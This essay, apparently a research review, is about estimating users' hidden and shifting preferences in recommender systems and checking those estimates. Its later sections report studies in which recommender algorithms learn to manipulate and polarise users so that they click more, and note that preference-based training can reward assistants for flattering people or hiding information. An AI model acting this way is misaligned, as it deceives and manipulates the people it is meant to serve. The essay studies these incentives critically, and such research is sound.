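Suppose a platform first shows returning users its most gripping videos. A student comes back after her exams and visits every day for a month because she has more free time. The model assumes a constant base rate, so it attributes her extra visits to what she watched. Because the visits go on for weeks, it will count the gripping videos as useful.

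The condition may be stricter than necessary. If the platform logs everything it shows and chooses items using only the log, the formula still gives the probability of the next visit given that log. Estimation might then work, although the theorem does not cover this case. But the rest of the model would have to be right, and the log does not include the student's exams. The model also defines a session as the items she interacted with, which depend on her mood as well as the feed. Agarwal and colleagues leave for future work the case where a session's length is related to its utility.

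### Why call the slow part utility?

The theorem separates a fast effect from a slow one, but it cannot show that the slow effect is utility. Treating it as utility requires an assumption about why people come back, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behavioural data can replace assumptions of this kind. Agarwal and colleagues support the assumption by citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are associated.

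The assumption that people return to a platform because they value it can fail in both directions. Someone may return for weeks to follow a quarrel that makes her miserable, or because her friends expect her to reply. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction, in which a person's visits may not depend on her experience on the platform. That is a serious omission for a method meant to detect unhealthy use, since an established compulsion can also keep people returning over the long term. A video that shows her how to mend a dripping tap is very useful to her but gives her no reason to return, so its estimated utility would be low.

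They accept that the model will be only approximately correct, but expect it to indicate the direction of utility better than engagement does, at least in aggregate. That seems plausible for a news site, where good articles bring readers back, but less so for a job board, where users stop visiting once they get the best possible recommendation.

### A million visits by one user

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on one simulated user at a time, with 1,000 items in ten dimensions, decay rates of 4 and 1, and sessions of one to six randomly chosen items. The estimates of the user's two lists became more accurate with more data. They were very poor when the decay rates were equal and improved sharply as the gap widened, until the fast rate was about four times the slow one.

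Each sample in the paper is a run of 1,000 sessions. The test that varied the decay rates used 1,024 samples, which is 1,024,000 sessions for a single user. Someone who opened an app five times a day would need about 560 years to produce that many sessions, and about 55 years to produce even a hundred samples.

No one's preferences stay fixed for that long, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that changes in a user's utility can distort the estimates. They suggest pooling people who behave alike into a single "super user". A thousand people with a thousand visits each would supply enough data, but all of them would need to have the same tastes, impulses and decay rates. The result would also describe the group.

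They then recommended the ten items with the highest estimated utility and compared the result with a system that maximised engagement, modelled as the sum of moreishness and utility. Their method reached the maximum possible score of 0.5. The engagement system lost almost half of that when the user's impulses conflicted even slightly with what she found useful. This left its score only slightly above the 0.25 given to an item unrelated to what she finds useful.

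However, the drop partly results from how they generated the items. Every item lay close to one of ten perpendicular directions, with very few in between. When the balance shifted slightly towards moreishness, nearly all of the top ten switched from the useful cluster to the moreish one. If items had pointed in every direction, the engagement system would have chosen partly useful ones, and its score would have stayed above 0.4 when the conflict was slight. The simulation supports the general point that the two objectives can favour different items, but we can infer little about real catalogues from the size of the loss. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the model on real users.

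### One trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, estimate value without needing long records of behaviour. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no property of each recommendation, and behaviours such as clicks and replies as evidence about it. To give "value" a definite meaning, the designer picks an anchor, a behaviour whose connection with value she is willing to assume. On Twitter, they used the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

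An example with invented numbers shows how an anchor works. Suppose people press the button on 2 per cent of the notifications they click on but don't value, and never on those they do value. If they press it on 0.7 per cent of all the notifications they click on, then they didn't value 35 per cent (0.7/2) of those notifications and did value the other 65 per cent.

The log does not contain the 2 per cent figure, so Milli and colleagues had to estimate it, and for that they needed to know how often people click on worthless notifications. They took this rate from notifications that Twitter had sent at random, assuming that none of these had any value and that half of those chosen by the algorithm did. They describe this step as a rough heuristic. For example, if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click on its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value.

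They fitted the model to three days of data from millions of users. A click implied a 65 per cent chance that the user valued the notification, a reply 93 per cent, a favourite 95 per cent and a retweet 96 per cent. An earlier version treated all behaviours as independent pieces of evidence and produced impossible results, including a "probability" of −99.74 for people who turned notifications off. Another did not account for how often people click on a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. In that version, a click lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the notification from 50 per cent to 32 per cent.

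In the invented example, suppose the model assumes that people press the button on 1 per cent of worthless notifications, whether or not they have clicked. The same press rate of 0.7 per cent on clicked notifications would then imply that 70 per cent of them were worthless. Letting the chance of a press depend on whether the person had clicked fixed the problem.

Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its results made sense, such as whether a favourite was stronger evidence of value than a click. They did not score it by engagement, because that can't test a measure of value that is supposed to differ from engagement. The principle is right, but the test was lenient because they had added the missing link after seeing results that looked wrong.

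Staying on a tweet for more than 20 seconds implied a 99 per cent chance that the user valued it. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues makes this result less reassuring, because people also linger on moreish content. A post that holds their attention but never annoys them enough to press the button will count as valuable. Pressing the button is also ambiguous. Someone might press it on posts she loves because she wants to spend less time on Twitter.

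### Reading satisfaction from the pattern of responses

The same response can mean different things from different people. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, cite a study in which news readers clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15 per cent of the time. Interaction-grounded learning tries to work out what each user's responses mean without a designer assigning a weight to every signal. It treats satisfaction as hidden and makes three assumptions:

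- A given user expresses satisfaction, or the lack of it, in the same way for all content.
- If recommendations were random, she would be indifferent to them more than half the time.
- Each kind of response from her corresponds to only one level of satisfaction.

The algorithm then estimates from her response which item she saw. Suppose she is equally likely to see any of ten items, and she shares the two she loves and scrolls past the eight she is indifferent to. If she scrolls past an item, it is equally likely to be any of the eight, so the probability of each rises only from 10 to 12.5 per cent. If she shares it, the probability of each of the two she loves rises to 50 per cent. Under the assumptions, indifference can at most double an item's probability, so a larger increase must mean that she reacted strongly.

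Nobody had to tell the algorithm what sharing means, and a different response could reveal another user's preferences. In one simulation of 100 users, half used words in the opposite sense to the other half, and the algorithm correctly separated both the users and the words.

But the probabilities would jump just as much if she shared posts because they made her angry. An algorithm with only two levels, satisfied and not satisfied, treats every strong reaction as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues therefore let a user be satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied. The designer has to supply a definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, to tell satisfaction from dissatisfaction. Similarly, the toy reader's analyst needed to know which side one article was on.

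The third level made a large difference on data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users. The two-level version produced 34 per cent more dislikes than the company's hand-designed system (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 56) and 5 per cent fewer likes. With three levels, clicks, likes and dislikes were statistically indistinguishable from those of the hand-designed system, which is a good result for a method without access to the company's tuned weights. In a second comparison, on data from other dates, the three-level version produced 8 per cent fewer dislikes than the baseline, and a system trained only on clicks produced 31 per cent more.

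Since nobody knew these users' true satisfaction, Maghakian and colleagues had to score the systems by clicks, likes and dislikes. Counting dislikes is better than scoring by engagement alone, but a dislike is still a reaction in the moment. Each user also gave feedback only once, so the test could not show later regret. If a user always watches gripping videos to the end and scrolls past everything else, the algorithm will treat finishing a video as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that real people may respond differently to different content. For example, a reader who presses "like" on jokes might value an obituary without pressing anything.

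### Assuming that users know best

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MTRec*, assume that people maximise their total satisfaction over a whole series of clicks and skips. They call this satisfaction "mental reward" and infer it by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would make that behaviour sensible. For each action,

reward = Q(present situation, action) − γ · V(next situation)

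where Q is the long-run satisfaction that the user expects from the action, V is what she expects from the next situation onwards, and γ is the weight on the next step, as before. The method learns Q from her choices with a version of the logit model. Because satisfaction also varies with mood and circumstances, it estimates a spread of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. A recommender can then use these rewards as an extra training signal alongside clicks.

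Zhao and colleagues motivate the method with a user who clicks on an attractive headline and feels uncomfortable after reading the article. Their assumption fits this example badly. If she foresees the consequences of her clicks and still opens an article that will make the next few minutes unpleasant, V is low. The formula compensates by giving the click a higher reward, so a click she regrets would look like one she especially enjoyed.

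In tests on Amazon data, the extra signal slightly improved predictions of which products people would review next. With it, the strongest model for books ranked the right product above a wrong one 88.1 per cent of the time, up from 87.6. In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, the signal raised one recommender's click rate from 54 to 68 per cent and another's from 71 to 91. But Zhao and colleagues had learned the rewards for this test from 100,000 histories with click rates above 50 per cent, so it is unsurprising that the rewards encouraged clicks.

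They also ran a seven-day live test on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent, which they take as a sign that users were more satisfied. This judges the method by engagement, the measure they set out to correct. In the example with v = 3 and q = 0.8, a 7 per cent increase in session length would raise utility from 10 to 10.7 if the content had a longer span, but would lower it to 9.65 if the content was more moreish.

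The estimated rewards are harder to check. On average, the rewards fell over the first ten steps of users' histories, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as users getting tired. They also interpret the low rewards for some actions people took as evidence that behaviour and real preferences differ, but an inaccurate reward model would also give low rewards to some of those actions. They acknowledge that they have no systematic way to evaluate the rewards, and plan large studies with people.

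### Behaviour that reveals a conflict

If the person who watches videos until two o'clock every morning really wants to be asleep by eleven, all four methods would probably still recommend more of the same. In the model of Agarwal and colleagues, the fast effect has almost gone when she returns a day later, so her visits count towards utility or the base rate. The model of Milli and colleagues would give her videos a high probability of value because she watches for a long time and never presses "See less often". Interaction-grounded learning would detect strong responses to certain videos and no negative signals. MTRec assumes from the start that she is doing what satisfies her most.

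Other behaviour might show whether a user values what she watches or is merely hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks into the feed. A break lets system 2 take over, so it should affect someone who is merely hooked much more than someone who still wants to watch. If many people leave as soon as a break appears, the content is probably very moreish. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

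People also reveal a conflict between what they value and what holds their attention when they try to restrain themselves. If more users choose to add break reminders as a platform pursues engagement, that suggests the extra engagement is making them worse off. The number of visitors is also informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. When content becomes harder to stop consuming without becoming more valuable, those who still visit stay longer, but those with better alternatives stop visiting. A platform that looks only at the sessions it records will overlook the people who left.

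These signals are easier to collect than survey answers, and they don't require centuries of visits. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that they still depend on the designer's understanding of what a feature does to people, which cannot be learned from the data alone. Someone who leaves at a break may have been hooked until then, or the break may just have annoyed her.

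## How can an estimate of something unobservable be checked?

No log contains a user's hidden preference, so researchers have to check an estimate of it against something else and decide how far to trust that evidence. For example, the platform could ask the person who left at the break why she left, but it would then have to decide how far to trust her answer.

| What the estimate is compared with | What a good match can show | What it cannot show |
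|---|---|---|
| Preferences built into simulated users | The method works when its assumptions hold | The assumptions hold for people |
| Choices kept out of the training data | The estimate predicts behaviour under similar recommendations | The user wants what she chooses |
| Survey answers | The estimate agrees with what respondents report | Non-respondents would report the same, or the answers reflect utility |
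| Later behaviour, such as return visits | The inferred interest lasts | People come back because they benefit |
| Responses to planned changes in exposure | The model is right about what recommendations cause | The change was in preferences, or was good for the user |

### Simulated users

Researchers know users' true preferences only in simulations. Carroll and colleagues needed this knowledge to discover that their method was least accurate for the most harmful policy. It also lets researchers score the inferred preference separately from the predictions. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) reports both how often an agent handles new requests correctly and how often it correctly identifies the user's favourite option.

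However, if the simulated users follow the same choice model that the method assumes, the test cannot reveal that real people choose differently. Having a language model play the users avoids writing down a choice rule, but the results in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cast doubt on the common assumption that such a model has one fixed distribution of preferences to draw from.

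### Why predicting the next choice is not enough

Suppose the toy reader's opinion is 0.6 and all her articles have p = 1, so she clicks on 80 per cent of them. The best guess for each article is that she will click, which is right 80 per cent of the time. An analyst who wrongly puts her opinion at 0.2 would make the same guesses and be right just as often. Scoring the predicted probabilities would reveal this mistake, because this analyst expects her to click only 60 per cent of the time. But it would not reveal that an analyst had confused the persuaded reader with the busy one, because both click on 60 per cent of these articles.

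Held-out choices are usually made under the same recommender policy as those in the training data, so they rarely include the hostile articles that would distinguish those two readers. Zielnicki and colleagues used a harder test, predicting what people would watch after Netflix changed the page.

Researchers can also define a good estimate as one that predicts behaviour well. When Liu and colleagues prepared training data for their written summaries of users' preferences, they discarded any summary that failed to predict the user's choice. In later training, they rewarded summaries for making that choice more probable. "She loves celebrity gossip" and "she cannot resist celebrity gossip but wishes she could" would earn about the same reward, because both predict that she will choose celebrity gossip.

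A system may answer correctly without using its estimate of the user. *DyadMem* (2026) tests what language models remember about the people they work with. Open-weight models stored about 15 per cent of what they should have. In one set of results, 7.9 per cent of the answers that earned credit had no support in the memories the system retrieved.

### Asking people whether they will come back

Surveys provide evidence that is missing from click data. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Meta asked users of a large social media platform, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to return for more posts like that one. The question appeared at random, whether the person had watched the video or skipped it, and drew 63,708 answers from 18 countries. Other users rated how well a video matched their interests, or answered "Was this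 video worth your time?"

The researchers then predicted who would come back the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. A model that used each person's past and same-day behaviour was right 78 per cent of the time, and adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent. The chance that the model ranked a returning user above one who stayed away rose from 83 to 86 per cent overall, and from 63 to 70 per cent among people with little recorded activity. Neither of the other questions significantly improved the predictions.

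This is good evidence that people can forecast their own return, but weak evidence that the videos benefited them. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) cites earlier findings that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Asking whether a video was worth the time comes closer to measuring utility, but the answers did not help predict return. This is some evidence against Agarwal and colleagues' assumption that useful visits bring people back, although each answer concerned a single video and the test covered only the next day.

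Meta also trained a model to predict the survey answers from behaviour, and moved videos up or down the ranking when the model predicted a clear yes or no. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error almost as large, and "Not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent. In the abstract of the first version, Bakhshi and colleagues wrote that engagement fails to capture long-term satisfaction. In the published version, they refer only to future return and acknowledge that they have not established any longer-run value to users.

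Earlier reports from platforms were also mixed. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several companies had found that at least one of their surveys about individual items tracked long-term retention. Other surveys did not, depending on their wording and on how the company defined retention.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou asked viewers a more direct question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and let them tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). The question appeared on about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers answered it fewer than 2 per cent of the time, so the company got at most about one answer per 10,000 views.

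There were so few answers that clicks and watch time would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate part of the ranking model on the answers alone, then used its output to adjust the main ranking. In a seven-day live test in two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one and 0.5 per cent in the other, while dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about half a per cent in both.

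The live test shows that a platform can move the questionnaire answers in the intended direction. It is less clear whether those answers measure satisfaction better than behaviour does. To validate the questionnaire, Li and colleagues showed that satisfied viewers engaged with a video more than usual and dissatisfied viewers less. But they introduced the questionnaire because engagement is an unreliable sign of satisfaction, so agreement between the two can't show that the questionnaire is more reliable.

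### Who answers, and what they are answering

Low response rates are normal. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a Spotify survey shown to three million users, of whom just over 100,000 replied. If 60 per cent of viewers are satisfied with a video, but dissatisfied viewers are three times as likely to answer, only a third of the answers will be "satisfied".

Bakhshi and colleagues corrected for non-response by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, judged by characteristics such as age, region and activity on the platform. In the example, this would help only if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers differed in those characteristics. If annoyance alone makes one of two otherwise similar people answer, weighting doesn't correct the error. Kuaishou's design also leaves out people who swipe away at once, because the question appears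 only after seven seconds or half the video.

Even complete and honest survey answers may not measure utility as judged by a person's considered standard. Li and colleagues ask about "experienced utility", or how good something feels at the time, which they distinguish from long-term interests and values. The person who watches until two in the morning could truthfully tap "satisfied" after every video and still wish she had gone to bed. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, she loses time she could have spent elsewhere, which a question about one video does not cover. A platform could use a survey answer as the trusted signal in the method of Milli and colleagues, but it would still have to assume what the answer means.

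Users' answers also vary when their preferences have not changed. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) cites a study in which only 60 per cent of users gave an item the same rating the second time. Anyone who uses repeated surveys to detect preference shifts has to measure this noise first.

Personal values might be a more stable standard, but the words in a book review are weak evidence of them. In *On the Same Page?*, Doting (2026) compared value-related words in Goodreads users' reviews with those in the descriptions of books that standard recommenders suggested to them, and found a weak positive match. Doting did not ask the readers about their values, and a review of a war novel will probably mention power whatever its writer cares about.

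### What people do later

Returning to a particular item is more specific evidence than returning to the platform. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses clicks on posts that Pinterest users had saved earlier. The topics with the most lasting interest included event planning, health and home decor, where people often have a project to finish. Like return visits to the platform, this signal misses useful things that people need only once.

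*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses later behaviour to test language models on more than 7,000 real users of five Chinese platforms. A model reads a batch of someone's posts, updates a written profile of them, then predicts which topics on a list they will tag or bookmark next. A quarter of the listed topics are correct. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52 per cent of the correct topics, while random picking found 24 per cent.

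The most common mistake was choosing topics from the user's past that did not appear in her next batch. Wang and colleagues call these topics abandoned interests. Gemini 3 Flash picked 48 per cent of them, and most other models picked more. The record covers only 30 days, though, and someone who posts nothing about cycling for a week may like it as much as ever. The test can show that a model predicts too much repetition in posting, but some of the choices it counts as errors may be correct inferences about preference.

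Experiments that deliberately vary what users see, like Google's advertising experiments, avoid part of this problem. They show two groups different content for a time, then show both the same content. If a model correctly predicts how differently the groups then behave, it has passed a test that ordinary held-out choices do not provide, because the prediction depends on how it models change in users over time.

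### Planting a preference for a model to find

Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested whether a language model can recover a changing preference hidden in a long conversation. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) simulates 20 people whose preferences change with events in their lives. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) expands this to more than 1,000 people, who reveal their preferences indirectly.

The most detailed example is *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026). Its generator first sets a simulated user's preferences and when they change, then produces six months of conversation to match. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing between two and five related preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences. In one case, a restaurant owner who likes to be comforted with stories comes to prefer step-by-step plans after a fire and other events. Before a radio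 debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence, and the model being tested has to choose among five replies. One gives her a plan, and another tells the kind of story she used to like.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models on the full set of 4,245 questions, with 52.8 per cent. Guessing would give 20 per cent, but ten models scored lower because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history. Of two newer models tested on 200 changed preferences, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5 per cent.

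All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The difference was small, at 29 per cent of wrong answers instead of 25, and the models scored only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Most errors therefore had a cause other than failure to update. The clearest evidence of that failure comes from the two newer models. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence that stated the change raised their scores by 11 and 22 points.

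*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when a later remark implied that an earlier one was no longer true. The best model scored 55.2 per cent, and models often accepted questions that assumed the old situation still applied.

### From planted preferences to people

In HorizonBench, a language model generates the changes that each event makes to the user's preferences. When three annotators saw the old preference and the event, the majority picked the intended new preference in 87 per cent of 60 cases, so the changes are mostly guessable. But this shows only that the annotators expect changes similar to those the model generates. Real people might react differently, and a restaurant owner, for example, might want stories more than ever after a fire.

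To make the changes realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. With a threshold of one point, the figure was 70 per cent. The benchmark includes only the large changes and makes them all sudden, so it does not test whether a model can follow slow drift.

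The survey has weaknesses. Some of the movement in ratings must be noise. Events that were cancelled or delayed might have shown how much ratings move without the event, but the estimate leaves them out. All but one of the participants were between 18 and 39, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. The survey also sets only how often and by how much preferences change, not in which direction.

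In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) generate users whose preferences undergo gradual, abrupt, recurring and context-dependent changes, but their episodes last only 12 to 20 turns. They acknowledge that a system trained on generated users may learn patterns specific to the generator instead of learning to solve the problem. They therefore also tested their system on HorizonBench and on the histories of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks and labelled their own preferences.

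*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real life. The researchers collected daily logs from 42 people over four to six weeks and tested whether models could predict each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The best model got 55 per cent right from the logs, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, and 73 per cent when also given a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. About half of the logged events were synthetic, and the researchers had written some of these to express the survey preferences, so the score might have been lower with only the real events. Because the benchmark has one set of answers per person, it also can't test whether a model detects changes in preferences.

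Success on planted preferences is therefore a useful minimum. If a model misses a change when the data contain clear evidence of it, it will probably miss real changes too. But passing the test only shows that the model can follow a conventional story about how people change, which is much easier than finding out how a particular person changed.

### A design that combines the checks

A platform could combine a repeated survey, randomised exposure and held-out behaviour so that each tests something the others take for granted. Suppose the music service wants to check a model which estimates that its recommendations have given listeners a taste for jazz. With their consent, it could do the following:

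1. Ask a random sample of listeners to rate several kinds of music, and ask some of them again three days later.
2. For three months, show a random half of the sample more jazz. Fill a few places on everyone's slates at random.
3. Repeat the ratings every month. On some mornings, ask listeners whether they are glad they spent the previous evening's time on the service. Send extra reminders to a random subset.
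4. Record the model's predictions of each listener's future choices and ratings, then give both groups the same recommendation policy and the same jazz for a month and compare.

| Part of the design | Assumption it tests | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Second rating after three days | A changed rating means a changed person | Ratings move as much in three days as in three months |
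| Extra reminders | People who answer resemble those who don't | Listeners who needed reminders answer differently |
| More jazz for one group | The model is right about how exposure changes preferences | The gap between the groups differs from the prediction |
| Random places on the slate | The choice model holds for items the policy would not pick | Predictions are good for the usual items and poor for the random ones |
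| Choices in the final month | The estimated preference is still accurate | Older or simpler estimates predict just as well |
| Morning-after question | Choices reflect what people want on reflection | The model predicts listening well but gladness badly |

Disagreements between the parts would be especially informative. If the group that heard more jazz went on choosing more of it in the final month but rated it no higher, the exposure probably made jazz habitual or familiar rather than better liked. Comparing each listener's first and last ratings would also show individual changes, which group averages can hide, as Lanzetti and colleagues showed. The morning-after question still relies on listeners being sincere and knowing what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this.

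The design would need many people. If ratings on a seven-point scale typically differ by about 1.5 points from the average, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 between the groups takes about 3,500 answers from each. At the response rate of the Spotify survey, that means more than 100,000 invitations per group. Checking the estimate for one listener would require many ratings from her. If her ratings vary by about a point from day to day, confirming that her liking for jazz has risen by one point would take about 16 ratings before the change and 16 after.

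## Which preferences should a recommender serve once they can change?

Suppose the music service finds from these checks that its recommendations did give a listener a taste for jazz. It still has to decide whether to keep recommending jazz. The same problem arises in value learning, because even a perfect estimate of a preference doesn't determine what a system should do if acting on the preference can change it. A system rewarded for satisfying people's current preferences can also earn more reward by changing those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

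### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm that maximises clicks does best by changing users to make them more predictable, because it can then show them items they will reliably click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

It is much harder to support the claim that existing systems already do this than the claim that they have an incentive to. Changing someone's mind is slow, and the resulting gain in clicks may be tiny compared with the noise and with the gain from showing people things they already like. A system can also make someone more predictable by introducing them to a channel they will keep watching, which gives them new information without necessarily changing their preferences. The experiments on real feeds produced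 mixed evidence of lasting change, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders to deliberately shift users' political beliefs, but did not set out to prove that this is happening now.

A recommender can gain clicks by changing what a user likes. Suppose a user clicks on five items a day. The system could show her things she likes less for 20 days, during which she clicks on three a day, and so change her taste that she clicks on six a day from then on. It would lose 40 clicks in those 20 days and gain one a day afterwards, so a system that plans more than 60 days ahead would come out ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a later paper led by Carroll,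 proves a general version for a user with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, a system that maximises current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

A real system might never discover this. In the Choc-Kale model, a little noise was enough to hide the long-run difference between two actions.

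### When training reveals the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that an algorithm would learn to act on. An incentive to change users can stay hidden because the algorithm optimises only the next click. Krueger et al. worry that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could lead the algorithm to act on that incentive.

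They tested this with a simple game in which a system repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. An algorithm that maximises only its immediate reward should therefore always defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel on the same reward, repeatedly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, because learners that had been cooperating were collecting the benefits when they were compared.

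Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. It averaged the rewards for each action without accounting for its previous action. A learner that keeps cooperating gets a reward of 0 each time, while one that keeps defecting gets −0.5, so even an algorithm that gives no weight to future rewards can estimate a higher value for cooperating.

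Cooperating in this game corresponds to giving up some immediate benefit to change users in a way that brings a later one. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in any topic they saw. Training by selection made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can increase it.

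The proposed remedy moves each learner to a different group of users at every step, so that another learner benefits from any change it causes. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that plans ahead. It recommends 30 political articles to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A strongly left-wing user initially clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Articles from the opposing side make her more partisan, an effect based on studies of social media users.

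With a left-wing user, the system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out which side she was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed her right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on but which made her more left-wing. It then showed her mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave centrists what they already liked.

A much simpler rule earned similar rewards. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm consistently learned to polarise users even though a safer policy was almost as good. But the small gain also supports the sceptics, and suggests that a company would lose little by giving up this kind of manipulation.

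Under one definition, a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had recommendations not affected preferences. That definition would also cover a tutor who assigns easy poems to build a taste for harder ones. We need a standard for judging preferences that change before we can tell welcome influence from unwelcome.

### One user, four verdicts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* uses the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos. If a system shows him one, he becomes a believer and wants more. If it stops showing them, he returns to his earlier view. Seeing a conspiracy video is worth −100 to him as a sceptic and 100 as a believer. The table gives the total value of always showing him conspiracy videos, assuming that the system makes three recommendations and that seeing none is worth 0.

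| Preferences used to judge each video | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at the time | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 300 |
| Those he started with | −300 | 300 |
| Those he would have had without the system | −300 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 |
| Those he has at the end | 300 | 300 |

A recommender that turns Bob from a sceptic into a believer succeeds if it is judged by his preferences at each moment or by those he ends up with. Judging it by his initial preferences would favour keeping him a sceptic if he started as one, but also keeping him a believer if he started as one. In the second case, the best policy would be to win him back if he began to have doubts. Judging it by the preferences he would have had without the system counts against a constant supply of videos, whether he starts as a sceptic or a believer.

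Another possible standard is the preferences Bob wants to have. He might enjoy the videos but wish he didn't, and the table doesn't record that wish.

Most people would probably side with the sceptical Bob. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons at first, comes to love them, and loses interest whenever they stop, and many parents would approve of that change. The paper makes the same point with other stories, and suggests that a case's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right standard.

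### Eight standards and their failures

The paper's model has five parts: the possible situations s, the system's actions a, the person's possible cognitive states θ, a rule for how situations and cognitive states change, and a reward function R for each cognitive state. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. The standards differ in whose evaluation counts at each step t:

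present preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

initial preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)

final preferences: Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H), where H is the end of the period

A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because as a sceptic he wants the system never to show the videos, and as a believer he wants it always to show them. The paper compares eight standards and finds that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical.

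Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come closest to using present preferences. Using final preferences resembles the usual way of training chat assistants, where people compare finished answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. People may judge better when looking back, but relying on that judgement also rewards an assistant for flattering them or hiding information before they judge.

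A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still have reason to change that person, although using initial preferences seems to remove any such reason. The paper shows this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to write, which changes his preferences, and then keeps him writing although he now values each step at −10. The result is the same if the system serves the preferences he would have had without it, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It is also the same if a designer decides that his ambition is the only preference that counts.

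A stricter standard requires the person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the system had done nothing. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this standard is to do nothing. The paper's own, more permissive proposal accepts a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. Among those policies, it picks one that cannot be improved for any of these states without making it worse for another. This allows influence that the person would welcome in every state, but for Bob it again leaves only inaction.

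The eighth standard, looking only one step ahead, doesn't reliably prevent influence either. A shorter horizon rules out forms of influence that take a long time to work, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. For example, clickbait raises engagement now and reduces trust later, so a short-sighted system recommends it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

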